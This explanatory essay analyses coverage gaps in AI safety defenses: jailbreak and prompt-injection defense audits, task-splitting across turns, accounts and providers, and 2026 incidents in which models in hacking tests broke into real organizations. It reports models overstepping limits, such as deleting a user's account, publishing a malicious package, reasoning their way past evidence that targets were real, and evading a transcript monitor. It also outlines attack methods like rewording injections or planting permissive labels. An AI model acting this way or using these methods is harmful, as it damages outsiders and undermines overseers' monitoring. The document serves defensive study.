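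The system covers only these weapons. It also checks each conversation separately, so it isn't designed to catch a task that an attacker spreads over several conversations.

### An audit of six defenses

In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) audited six defenses for open-weight models that people run on their own computers. They identified the assumption behind each defense and predicted the results they would see if that assumption were false. Then they tested the defenses on six models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, producing 13,800 records.

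| Defense | Method | Assumption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SmoothLLM | Changes random characters in copies of the prompt and takes a vote on the answers | The attack depends on a fragile string at the end |
| Erase-and-Check | Deletes text from the end and checks the rest | Without the attacker's ending, the harmful request is recognizable |
| Self-Denoised Smoothing | Hides some words, has the model fill them in, and takes a vote | Filling in the words removes the attack but keeps the meaning |
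| Semantic Smoothing | Rewords the prompt several ways and takes a vote | Rewording breaks the attack |
| Perplexity filter | Flags text that a language model finds improbable | Attacks don't read like ordinary text |
| Sequential monitor | Checks the conversation after every turn | Harmful turns raise the suspicion score in time |

The first five defenses inspect one prompt at a time. Pratap and colleagues tested them on 100 fluently written jailbreaks from more than 40 public sources. The attacks succeeded 13.3% of the time on average without a defense, and between 10.7% and 16.0% with one, depending on the defense. The perplexity filter flagged none of the 3,000 records, consistent with its inventors' warning that it fails on prompts written by people.

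The audit also concludes that defenses can make models less safe, because 11 of the 30 combinations of model and defense had a higher attack success rate than the undefended model. The evidence is weak. Five of the 11 increases occurred with Erase-and-Check or the perplexity filter, which can only block prompts and so can't make a model comply with one. Random variation between runs more likely explains those five, and perhaps some of the others.

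For the sequential monitor, Pratap and colleagues used a different test, in which the attacker spread each task over four turns of a conversation. The attacks succeeded 42.1% of the time on average, including on the four models that had refused every single-prompt attack.

| Model | Single prompt, no defense | Split over four turns, with the monitor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-r1 | 0% | 75.7% |
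| Granite 4.1 | 56% | 59.9% |
| Phi-4 | 24% | 56.1% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0% | 34.9% |
| Gemma 4 | 0% | 21.0% |
| OLMo-3.1 | 0% | 5.0% |

The two columns come from different sets of attacks, and only the monitor was active in the second, so the 42.1% doesn't show how the other five defenses perform on split tasks or how much the monitor helped. But DeepSeek-r1 was the model most vulnerable to split tasks, despite its perfect record on single prompts.

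The monitor raised an alarm in only 12.1% of the conversations in which the attack succeeded. It also raised one in 15.1% of the other conversations. Pratap and colleagues count these as false alarms, but all 6,000 conversations appear to have been attacks, so some of those alarms may have been justified.

The monitor performed poorly although it could inspect the whole conversation. It keeps a running total, G, and updates it after each turn:

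G = max(0, G + score of the latest turn)

The monitor gives a turn a positive score if it looks more like an attack than like ordinary use, and a negative score otherwise. It raises an alarm when G reaches a threshold. If all four turns look ordinary, G stays at zero, so the monitor is in effect still scoring each turn on its own.

The monitor was built for split tasks, so this failure was inside its threat model. The failure may also reflect this version of the monitor more than the idea behind it, because the inventors hadn't specified how to combine evidence from different turns and the auditors chose the running total. The inventors had reported a 93% success rate for the defense on their own benchmark.

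### An espionage campaign made of ordinary tasks

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a real attack by a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. Anthropic detected the attack in mid-September 2025. The group's software divided it into technical tasks and gave them to separate instances of Claude. According to Anthropic, each task "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation", since security staff do similar work on their employers' own systems.

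Together, the tasks were an attempt to break into about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. A handful of the break-ins succeeded. Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

Besides splitting up the work, the attackers falsely told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defenses. This lie was an ordinary jailbreak, so the case involved more than a coverage gap.

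Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. At its peak, the campaign made thousands of requests, at a rate of several operations per second. That pattern is visible only across many requests, and it exposed the campaign too late to prevent every break-in. Anthropic then investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it identified them. Afterwards, it improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began developing ways to detect such operations earlier.

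### Monitoring across conversations and accounts

A slower attacker might never produce such a burst of activity. *Magnet* (2026) reports that people can accumulate harmful capability over separate sessions, in several subject areas and with several model families. It recommends that monitors track what a user gets the system to produce over time, whatever the user's apparent intent. However, a legitimate researcher may accumulate much the same material.

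An attacker can also split a harmful task across several accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tested a standard monitor, which judges one agent's context at a time, on cyberattacks divided this way. At modest false alarm rates, the monitor caught only about 20% of them, compared with nearly all attacks that stayed within one context.

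Their own monitor groups similar requests from different accounts. If a group contains enough moderately suspicious requests, a language model reviews the most suspicious ones together to determine whether they belong to one attack. Most requests never reach this step, so the delay is negligible for about 99% of traffic.

With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught 65.8% of attacks while refusing something in 1.47% of harmless conversations. At the same false alarm rate, the standard monitor caught 55%. A more sensitive setting caught 85% of attacks with a false alarm rate of 4.30%, compared with 9.01% for a standard monitor that caught as many. An attack counted as caught if the monitor blocked any part of it, so an attacker could have made considerable progress before being blocked.

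As with the fine-tuning audits, false alarms would burden a large service, since a rate of 1.47% means 14,700 false alarms per million harmless conversations. Real services may also have far more than 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, and the new monitor's advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew.

In a two-month exercise with six human attackers, the monitor also caught all 29 sessions in which a task was split within one conversation. The contrast with the 12.1% in the audit suggests that the way a monitor combines evidence matters as much as the amount it can inspect. Brown and colleagues don't consider the problem solved, because a determined attacker can still hide the connections between requests and complete part of a task.

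Sun and colleagues found a more basic limit when they tested ten monitoring policies on attackers whose accounts the service couldn't link. Each policy was allowed to block at most 1% of harmless requests for the same parts and 0.5% of other harmless traffic. Every policy either failed to stop the attacks or blocked too many harmless requests. The same set of requests can come from one attacker with several accounts or from several unrelated users, and the service can't see who combines the answers.

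More reliable identity checks would help, but they would reduce privacy somewhat and disadvantage people who can't or won't identify themselves. Anthropic can already require users to verify their identity when it detects signs of abuse. But even a verified account can mislead a monitor. In one campaign Anthropic describes, an attacker worked for a month entirely through stolen API keys, so the requests appeared to come from the keys' owners.

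### The privacy cost of keeping records

A monitor can compare today's request with last week's only if it has some record of last week's. But many businesses want zero data retention, which means the provider keeps none of their prompts or answers. When Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in 2026, it required business customers to accept 30 days of retention. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that companies such as Microsoft restricted internal use in response, and that Anthropic reversed the policy less than three months after launch.

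Anthropic now offers eligible customers zero data retention as a temporary arrangement while it introduces Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that monitors automatically and lets customers keep the retained data in cloud storage they control. Storing the data this way addresses the objection to Anthropic holding it, but will probably make it harder to compare requests from different customers.

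OpenAI is testing another approach, which is meant to find misuse across related interactions under zero retention and send OpenAI only a narrowly defined safety signal (Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026). If it works, it could considerably reduce the loss of privacy, but an investigator who starts with only that signal has less evidence for deciding whether an alarm was false.

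### Work spread over several providers

Even a provider that kept everything would see only its own traffic. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) shows why this matters. In one test, an attacker wanted working code with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus, the stronger model, refused, and Llama 2 70B could rarely write code that worked. The attacker succeeded at most 3.3% of the time with either model alone but 43% with both, and Opus never had to write anything harmful.

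That was the largest gain among the pairs tested. Another weak model, Mixtral 8x7B, succeeded 25% of the time alone and only 31% with Opus. GPT-4 judged the results, and all the models are now old. But the problem for safety testing remains, because a test of Opus alone would have shown it refusing correctly every time.

Anthropic's 2026 report describes a network of more than 20 dating apps that split its work among several companies' models. Claude wrote messages for over 4,700 invented people, who talked with at least 25,000 real people in two weeks. Other models made pictures and suggested replies for paid workers. The apps advertised the service as fully human. Anthropic says the deception was "not visible from inside any exchange" because Claude's instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play app.

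In another case, a platform for biologists used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse, and used a zero-retention service to hide its users' requests. Anthropic's classifier had worked as intended, but the company could not tell from a blocked request what answer the user got elsewhere.

Anthropic shared its findings with the other AI labs affected in both cases. Such sharing helps after one company has recognized an attack, but it doesn't let any company continuously monitor requests across all providers. For that, providers would have to pool their customers' requests, which would raise the same privacy objections on a larger scale. And models that people run on their own computers, like the six in the audit by Pratap and colleagues, have no provider that could contribute records.

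## Test environments left out of labs' security plans in 2026

AI labs also run their models in test environments with the safeguards switched off, to measure how well a model can break into computers before they release it. A common test is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model gets a fictional scenario and has to find a secret hidden on another machine in a simulated network.

Labs turn off their classifiers when they test what a model can do in an attack. Anthropic's classifiers would otherwise flag the test soon after processing its instructions, because the instructions ask for hacking. The lab would learn that its classifiers work, but not what an attacker who got past them could do with the model. The model keeps its safety training during the test, but it is instructed to attack, so the protection of outsiders depends mainly on containing the test environment. Anthropic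 wrote in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that such testing "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained".

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing with reduced safeguards had got past their isolation controls and compromised systems at Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also describes the incident. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of its own tests and found that Claude models had broken into the systems of real organizations. The Claude models had reached the internet through an open connection, without needing to get past any controls.

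### An open connection that nobody had checked

In every case, the prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. The exercises were built by Irregular, a company that tests models for several AI labs. Irregular's machines were connected to the internet, but Anthropic says neither company knew this.

Anthropic calls the cause a misconfiguration, but also a "misunderstanding" with its partner. The first term suggests that both companies wanted a sealed environment and someone set it up wrongly, while the second suggests that they may never have agreed on whether to seal it. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* doesn't establish which happened. Irregular writes that it made internet access available unintentionally, but also that realistic tests sometimes need controlled access. It promises to document each exercise's setup and assumptions more clearly.

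Other labs had relied on the same safeguard. OpenAI (2026) reported that its models were also told they had no internet access in Irregular's exercises, and that one exploited a real website. Meta confirmed a similar case. In *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, Martin (2026) quotes a spokesperson who called the three labs' cases "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" and declined to say whether other clients were affected.

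Irregular had also assumed that no real company shared the name of the fictional one in an exercise. It normally checks such names, but this one matched a real domain, and models that couldn't find the secret in the simulation attacked the real company instead. The match would have been harmless if the environment had been sealed.

Anthropic eventually counted four incidents, involving seven runs of between 10 and 34 hours each.

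| Model | Effect on outsiders | How the model's reasoning described the target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Took control of a third party's machine and read one person's personal information | Part of the exercise |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Took user data from a real company and, in at least one run, deleted a user's account | A real company that was part of the exercise |
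| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems, then entered a security company's database | Simulated |
| Internal research model | Broke into one company's systems | Simulated, until it recognized a real company and stopped |

### How the fourth incident was missed

Anthropic began its review on July 23, 2026, and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. By the next day it had identified three incidents. None of the organizations involved had contacted it, and the two it reached before publishing its account on July 30 hadn't noticed the intrusions.

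The review covered 141,006 runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. Six of them, or about one in 23,500, had led to a break-in. Anthropic had usually reviewed a sample of transcripts after the tests, but a random sample of 1,000 from this set would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six. Irregular adds that the trouble usually started hundreds of turns into a run, so a reviewer who read only the beginning of a transcript would have missed it.

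The July review also missed the Opus 4.6 incident from January. Anthropic had used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent overlooked a set from tests that also had internet access, including the one with this incident. Staff found the set in August while preparing material for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. The search had the same weakness as the tests, since both depended on knowing which environments had internet access.

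The next search could find internet connections that nobody knew about. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking, for signs of internet access such as web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts, so the search still relied on a model's judgment. It found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

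### The security effort in spring

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide security effort that began in early April, after the security team concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defenses. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams paused most new features. Among other changes, staff reduced the number of accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data, blocked outgoing traffic from computing clusters by default, and tightened the company's own isolated environments. Most teams had met their targets by early summer.

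Anthropic wrote on August 31 that the security work it began in April had missed evaluations, especially third-party evaluations. The earliest of the three incidents the company disclosed in July also dated from April.

The hacking tests were easy to overlook because Anthropic's security effort was mainly meant to protect the company, and the tests ran on separate infrastructure with no access to its sensitive systems or customer data. Everything in the exercises was fictional, so they seemed to carry little risk. Anthropic did consider that a model might hack its way out of the company's own systems, but a model in a partner's environment with an open connection didn't need to break out. The danger was to outsiders who had no part in the tests. Irregular makes the related point that most security tools protect an organization from attackers, and few protect everyone else from a capable model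 the organization is running.

Anthropic also says that its internal security did not contribute to the July incidents. That seems right for the systems the effort covered, and it shows that a company can meet its own security targets while its models break into someone else's computers.

### Two diagnoses

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs the test). The models had been instructed to find a secret and told they had no internet access, so it was arguably reasonable for them to treat whatever they reached as part of the simulation. Anthropic criticized how far Mythos 5 went, but was somewhat encouraged that its newest model, the internal research model, had stopped after recognizing a real target.

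By September, Anthropic had changed its view and saw two failures in the models' behavior. The models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning, and had been willing to cause harm to finish a task, which it calls recklessness. Anthropic also wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

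The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the results of its actions one at a time, without the rest of the transcript, and the copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had called them real about 1% of the time. Anthropic also replayed the transcript from the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, adding clearer evidence that the internet was real. The model then acknowledged that its target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it carried on about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that it was on the public internet stopped it from following its original plan, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

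The other models' behavior was more mixed. Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission. In replays, it acted against the company 69% of the time. A notice on the company's system forbidding access lowered this to 23%, and in nearly all of those replays the model only read data. An explicit prohibition from the operator lowered it to zero. The research model's decision to stop looks less reassuring than it did in July, because in replays from the point of that decision, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

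The operational diagnosis has support beyond the open connection, because both models were left with an impossible task and no working way to quit. The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and then tried to give up. A fault in Anthropic's harness prevented it from ending the task, and it tried to quit seven more times. The research model's target shut down automatically partway through the exercise. When Anthropic replayed that moment and told the model it could quit if the environment had failed, it quit within four turns every time.

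Models also misbehaved when testers had given them internet access on purpose, so a false statement about internet access can't explain every case. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) provided access in tests that began on July 25 so that models could download tools as a real attacker would. OpenAI says AISI identified 19 events in which models went beyond the scope of the tests, two of them involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic says Mythos 5 also took unauthorized actions in AISI's testing. The prompt listed some systems as off limits but didn't explain how the models could use the internet.

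Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with exercises designed to teach it to respect boundaries, such as tasks it could complete only by getting around a legitimate obstacle, where the right response was to stop. It released a version trained without them because employees found that version more usable and weak evidence suggested the exercises made the model lazy. Anthropic now calls this decision a mistake and thinks it probably contributed to the model's unusually poor behavior.

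In a later simulation of the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates probably overstate the danger because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behavior and the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly concluding that they were in a simulation.

The two diagnoses are compatible. Anthropic still believes that the incidents wouldn't have happened in properly isolated environments, and a more careful model would have done much less damage in a badly isolated one. The July account understated the models' role in the incidents, but it was right to emphasize containment.

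### Misconfiguration or coverage gap?

If both companies meant the environment to be sealed, the open connection was an implementation bug. Closing the connection would fix it.

That repair would not help with the next environment that someone set up wrongly. Anthropic concluded that it had relied mostly on one layer of protection, the environment's configuration, when it needed several. Its plan included no reliable check of that layer, and an open connection was easy to overlook because most models stayed inside the simulation and never used it. In Powell's terms, the tests' safety depended on an assumption whose coverage nobody had measured.

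The label "coverage gap" is useful only if there is separate evidence of what the security plan covered. Otherwise every bug would count as one, since someone could always have checked for it. Anthropic provided good evidence in this case by describing the work it did in spring and saying that it had missed evaluations. So the incidents involved a bug in Irregular's environment and a coverage gap in Anthropic's security plan. If the companies never agreed that the environment should be sealed, it is harder to identify the bug, but Anthropic's plan still had a gap.

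Anthropic also ran something like the replay test, checking whether safeguards it uses elsewhere would have caught the first three incidents it found. Its cyber classifiers flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript. This result isn't very informative, because the classifiers would also flag a properly contained hacking exercise. A Claude Code classifier meant to stop an agent from taking dangerous actions on its own would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's.

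A third safeguard, which reviews transcripts afterwards for sabotage and unusual recklessness, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. The model's written reasoning had led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. Extending this monitor to partners' tests would therefore not have caught the worst incident, even though it would have closed the coverage gap.

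### New rules for test environments

Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models, and briefly paused its own, while it introduced new protections. Outside organizations that test these models with reduced safeguards must now commit to a set of practices that Anthropic also follows. Each practice replaces an assumption made in the earlier tests.

| Earlier assumption | New practice |
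| --- | --- |
| The environment is sealed | Verify the isolation before every evaluation, and have the model look for a way out under close human supervision |
| The model will stay within the exercise | State the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries in the prompt |
| The model can complete the task | Confirm before the run that a solution exists |
| Someone will notice if a run goes wrong | Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic live, and end any run that leaves its scope |

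Anthropic also asks testers to phrase boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If someone leaves a connection open, the instruction still applies, but the claim becomes false and may lead the model to conclude that the real internet is fake.

Instructions can lose their effect over a long run, though. When Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 transcript with a reminder of the permitted scope inserted, the model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came last in the transcript, but only 40% if it came three turns earlier. The replays started from points where the model was already misbehaving, so an instruction at the outset might work better. The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November 2026, cautions against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in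 safeguards. It advises testers to work out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions and network access, and to rehearse emergency shutdowns.

Live monitoring is difficult because a hacking exercise is full of attacks that the model is supposed to make. Irregular says existing tools flag most of this legitimate activity, and that it usually has only 48 to 72 hours to complete a set of tests. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec replies that this is essentially Irregular's job. Monitoring the network should be easier than judging the model's actions, at least in a sealed environment, where any connection other than the one to the model is a sign of trouble. Network monitoring also helped AISI, even though its tests allowed internet access. AISI noticed unusual data transfers three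 days after its tests began and contained the activity within about an hour.

Cutting every test environment off from the internet would make some tests less realistic, because real attackers use it. Anthropic allows no internet access by default but will consider exceptions if it and the partner can reliably detect and stop a run that goes beyond its scope. AISI took a similar approach. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests and resumed most of its work around October 1, after tightening its controls on internet access, adding live monitoring and reassessing the design of its tests.

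Outsiders can't easily check whether the partners have changed. Irregular has promised to recheck fictional names before each run, review more transcripts by hand and set up a team to challenge its assumptions about containment. But Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that Irregular's account includes no dates, no named people responsible for the fixes and no criteria for verifying them. He also objected that Irregular treats the cases as one incident because they share a cause. Irregular traces the problem to a single exercise, but Anthropic says each of its three July incidents involved a different exercise.

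METR's investigation may resolve some of this. Anthropic has agreed to give METR transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and to let employees share confidential information with it. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and both sides can extend it.

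## How coverage gaps differ from adaptive attacks

In all six cases so far, something got past a defense because the threat model had left it out. Most published research on broken AI defenses is about adaptive attacks, which stay within the threat model and show that the defense doesn't provide the promised protection there. A defense can fail in both ways, but the two failures require different tests and different fixes.

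### Attacking image defenses on their own terms

Adaptive testing developed around image classifiers. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. The usual attack on a classifier follows the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the picture raises the classifier's error fastest. Seven of the nine defenses made the gradient useless without making the classifier much harder to fool.

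Some of the defenses, for example, cleaned up each picture with a step that has no usable gradient. Athalye and colleagues ran the picture through that step as normal, but calculated the gradient as if the step did nothing. This gradient still points roughly the right way because the cleaned picture is close to the original. Against defenses that relied on randomness, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. They broke six of the seven defenses completely and the seventh partly. Two other defenses, which used adversarial training, kept 47% and 15% accuracy under attack.

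Athalye and colleagues kept every attack within the limit that the defense's designers had set on the size of the change. They remark that it is often easy to fool a classifier by exceeding the limit. Staying within it let them show that the designers' claims were false.

By 2020, designers were testing nearly all new defenses with adaptive attacks, up from almost none in 2017. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) still broke thirteen of these defenses, again under the threat models the designers had claimed. The designers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defense without adapting it to the new one. The attacks that worked were consistently simpler than the ones the designers had tried.

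Adaptive attacks can apparently be automated, at least in part, although Tramèr and colleagues concluded that they couldn't be. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) presents a tool that assembles an attack for each defense from known components. On 10 of 24 defenses, it found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples than the best standard tool, and on the rest it did about as well or better.

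### Twelve defenses for language models

Developers of language models mostly went back to testing defenses on fixed lists of known attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues showed how misleading this was in *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025). They attacked 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero.

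Nasr and colleagues' attacks all follow a four-step loop. The attacker proposes candidate texts, scores each by trying it on the defended model, selects the best, and uses them to update how it proposes the next batch. In one version, a language model rewrites the best candidates from the previous round. In another, reinforcement learning adjusts the weights of the model that writes the attacks. A third version uses gradients, which Nasr's team considers unreliable for text. People can also run the loop by hand, as more than 500 did in an online competition.

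| Type of defense | Defenses | Success of adaptive attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Special wording in the prompt | Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching | Above 95% |
| Special wording in the prompt | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
| Training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| Separate detector | PIGuard | 71% |
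| Hidden check | Data Sentinel | Above 80% |
| Hidden check | MELON | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defense |

The benchmarks differ from row to row, so the table can't rank the defenses. Data Sentinel's figure, for instance, is the model's accuracy on a task that the attacker substituted for the user's.

MELON shows why it matters what an attacker is assumed to know. It runs the agent a second time with a harmless request to summarize the tool outputs, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls again. The search reached a 76% attack success rate without any information about this design. An attacker who knew the design could tell the agent to behave innocently whenever it was summarizing, which raised the rate to 95%. The 76% is a failure even if MELON's threat model excludes the second attacker.

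On a selected subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human competitors collectively succeeded every time. A defense that withstands an automated search may therefore have done so only because the attack was weak. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful because they are easy to add and stop unsophisticated attacks.

Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr worked on several of these studies, so the evidence comes from a fairly small group of researchers. But a separate group at the University of Utah found similar results for web-browsing agents. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), attacks refined over up to ten rounds succeeded about 92% of the time on average across 10 defense setups for one kind of agent and 11 for another.

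### Spotlighting fails in both ways

Spotlighting puts markers around tool outputs. In the version *AutoDojo* (2026) describes, the system prompt also tells the agent never to follow instructions between the markers.

Nasr and colleagues measured success rates as low as 1% against defenses like spotlighting when they used the AgentDojo benchmark's fixed attacks. When they instead searched for text that would get past the defense, the rate rose above 95%. The attacker still used tool outputs, the channel that spotlighting covers, and changed only the text. Human competitors found another 265 successful attacks.

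Spotlighting does not mark tool descriptions, which is a coverage gap. In tests by Sakib and colleagues, malicious text in those descriptions succeeded about 54% of the time, no less often than without the defense. However, in the same tests, spotlighting also hardly helped on tool outputs, which it does mark.

Prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, is a cleaner example. Sakib and colleagues found that moving the untrusted text from outputs to descriptions was enough to escape this kind of defense, while Nasr and colleagues beat prompt sandwiching on outputs by changing the text.

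The 95% and 54% figures can't be compared, so they don't show that outputs are the more dangerous channel. The 95% came from a search for the best text in each situation, while the 54% came from a single text used on three models and only the banking tasks. A search aimed at descriptions might do just as well. Even the fixed attacks on outputs gave very different results, about 1% in one study and 17.4% in the other.

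### Watching more channels and closing one

Two papers from 2026 show what happens when developers attend to coverage. *ChannelGuard* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) presents a defense for systems in which one model plans, others use tools or read stored notes, and another writes the answer. The defense checks text at six points, including the user's message, tool results, stored memory and messages between models. At each point, it compares every sentence with 20 typical attack phrases and blocks the text if any sentence is too close in meaning to one of them.

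On two small open models, the defense lowered the success rate of attacks in the user's message from 80% to 3% for Qwen and from 77% to 10% for Llama. The researchers then in effect created a coverage gap by removing only the check on the user's message and leaving the other five running. The success rates rose back to 73% for Qwen and 77% for Llama.

ChannelGuard also blocked all 30 attacks in tool outputs on each of five models, but without it, none of those attacks had succeeded on four of the models and only two had on the fifth. With GPT-5, a filter run by the cloud provider stopped 54 of 90 attacks through tools and memory. A developer who counted only successful attacks would have seen zero and might not have realized that the application had no check of its own on those channels. Changing providers could remove the filter's protection.

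Attackers who knew the phrase list and reworded their text succeeded 57% to 67% of the time, almost exactly as often as with no defense. A classifier built on a language model did much better. It stopped every reworded attack on the two open models, though 43% still succeeded on GPT-5. But it checked only the user's input, not tool outputs. The obvious next step is to put a stronger detector at all six points, which nobody in this study tried. It would be slower than ChannelGuard's check, which takes about 5 milliseconds, and the results from Nasr and colleagues suggest that a determined attacker would learn to fool it too.

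Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026), in *One Word Opens the Gate*, found an unwatched channel inside a defense. Some developers use a small classifier to allow or block each action an agent tries to take. The classifier reads a description of the action and a question with two options, each of which has a short label, such as "allow", and a written definition. Only the definition is supposed to affect the decision, but in many designs the classifier also receives the label.

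The label sometimes comes from a configuration file or a tool's documentation, where an attacker might be able to change it. The researchers tried 198 words as the label for the permissive option and changed nothing else. On four of the six models tested, the most effective label made the classifier allow between 93% and 100% of the actions it should have blocked. The most accurate of the six went from allowing about 5% of those actions to allowing 100%.

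The other two models weren't affected, because their software sends only the definitions to the model. Developers can get the same result by replacing both labels with "A" and "B" before each call. This repair works even against an attacker who knows about it, because the attacker's word never reaches the model. But on one policy, the repair raised the share of legitimate actions that the classifier wrongly blocked from 25% to 36%.

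A different repair leaves the channel open and tells the model to ignore the labels. This seemed to work at first on the most accurate model, where the label from the original attack now succeeded only 4% of the time. The researchers then searched the same 198 words again and found another label that brought the rate back to 100%. The instruction therefore failed against an adaptive attack, while removing the channel remained effective.

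Removing one channel does not protect the others. One of the two models that never see the labels still reversed 41% of its correct decisions to block when the attacker added six lines of routine log text to a tool's output.

### The six cases compared

The table sets the main gap in each earlier case beside the evidence that would have exposed it.

| Case | What the threat model left out | Who found it | What would have revealed it | What repaired it |
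| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Certified image classifiers | A kind of change: shifts, rotations, soft lighting | Academic researchers | Testing with changes that look small but measure large | Training on rotations and shifts, for those changes only |
| Tool descriptions | An entry point | Academic researchers | Putting the same text in both places | A tool filter, which cost over half the completed tasks |
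| Permitted destinations | An exit point | Outside security researchers | Asking what a stranger's account could receive at each destination | In Claude Cowork, a check on whose account the data goes to |
| Customer fine-tuning | A stage in the model's life | Academic researchers | Repeating the safety tests after tuning | Tests of the tuned model, which attackers have since evaded |
| Split tasks | A larger unit of inspection | Academic researchers and Anthropic | Sending a whole task, then the same task in parts | Monitoring whole conversations and groups of accounts, with partial success |
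| Test environments | A setting: partners' tests | Anthropic, after OpenAI disclosed an incident | Checking for an internet connection before each run | Isolation checks and live monitoring, still hard for outsiders to verify |

Each test in the fourth column changes what the threat model left out, which a tougher version of the existing test wouldn't have done. A larger number of noisy copies of each picture would have given a more exact certificate for the same small changes, and more attempts to reach forbidden websites would have confirmed that Cowork's allowlist worked.

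People outside the team that built the defense found most of the gaps. This may be partly because a company that finds and closes a gap before release has little reason to publish it. The table also can't include gaps that nobody has found.

The account check in Cowork is the most complete repair, although it covers only one destination. Anthropic could specify exactly what legitimate traffic to that destination looked like. Nobody can specify a legitimate tool description or legitimate customer training data as exactly, and the repairs there are partial or expensive.

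### Is it really one problem?

A skeptic could say that the distinction makes no difference to the attacker. Someone who wants a company's data will try different texts and, if those fail, different channels. On this view, a coverage gap is just a weakness that an adaptive attacker finds by searching widely enough.

This description of the attacker is right. An attacker who can choose both the channel and the text can use the combination with the highest success rate. But the tests in these studies cover only some of those combinations. Nasr and colleagues searched over texts with the channel fixed by each scenario, and Sakib and colleagues compared two channels using one text, so neither result gives the highest success rate across all channels and texts.

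Searching harder for attacks won't uncover a new channel if the test fixes where the attacks go. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that AgentDojo has designated injection points, such as the body of an email or the contents of a file. *PISmith* (2026) trains a model to write injections for this benchmark and tells it in its instructions that the text will go into the agent's tool outputs. Ten times as many attempts would produce better injections for tool outputs, but they would never reveal that tool descriptions are also open to injection, because the model can't put text there.

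The reply is weaker when testers can choose what to test. Johann Rehberger noticed that Claude's code tool could upload files to a stranger's account, and he wasn't following a benchmark. Human testers can find new channels if their instructions allow it, but those instructions also have a scope, and Anthropic first closed Rehberger's report as out of scope.

The repairs also differ, even when one attack exploits both weaknesses. In the Utah study, the attacker shows the agent a harmless-looking pop-up, such as a notice that the session has expired, and rewrites it to suit each defense. The pop-up's button leads to a malicious address that appears in the page's code but not on the screen. A defense that reads only screenshots can't check the address, however well its developers train it against deceptive wording, so it needs access to the code. A defense that already reads the code needs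 better judgment. The 92% average combines both problems, so a developer would have to test them separately to know which repair to make first.

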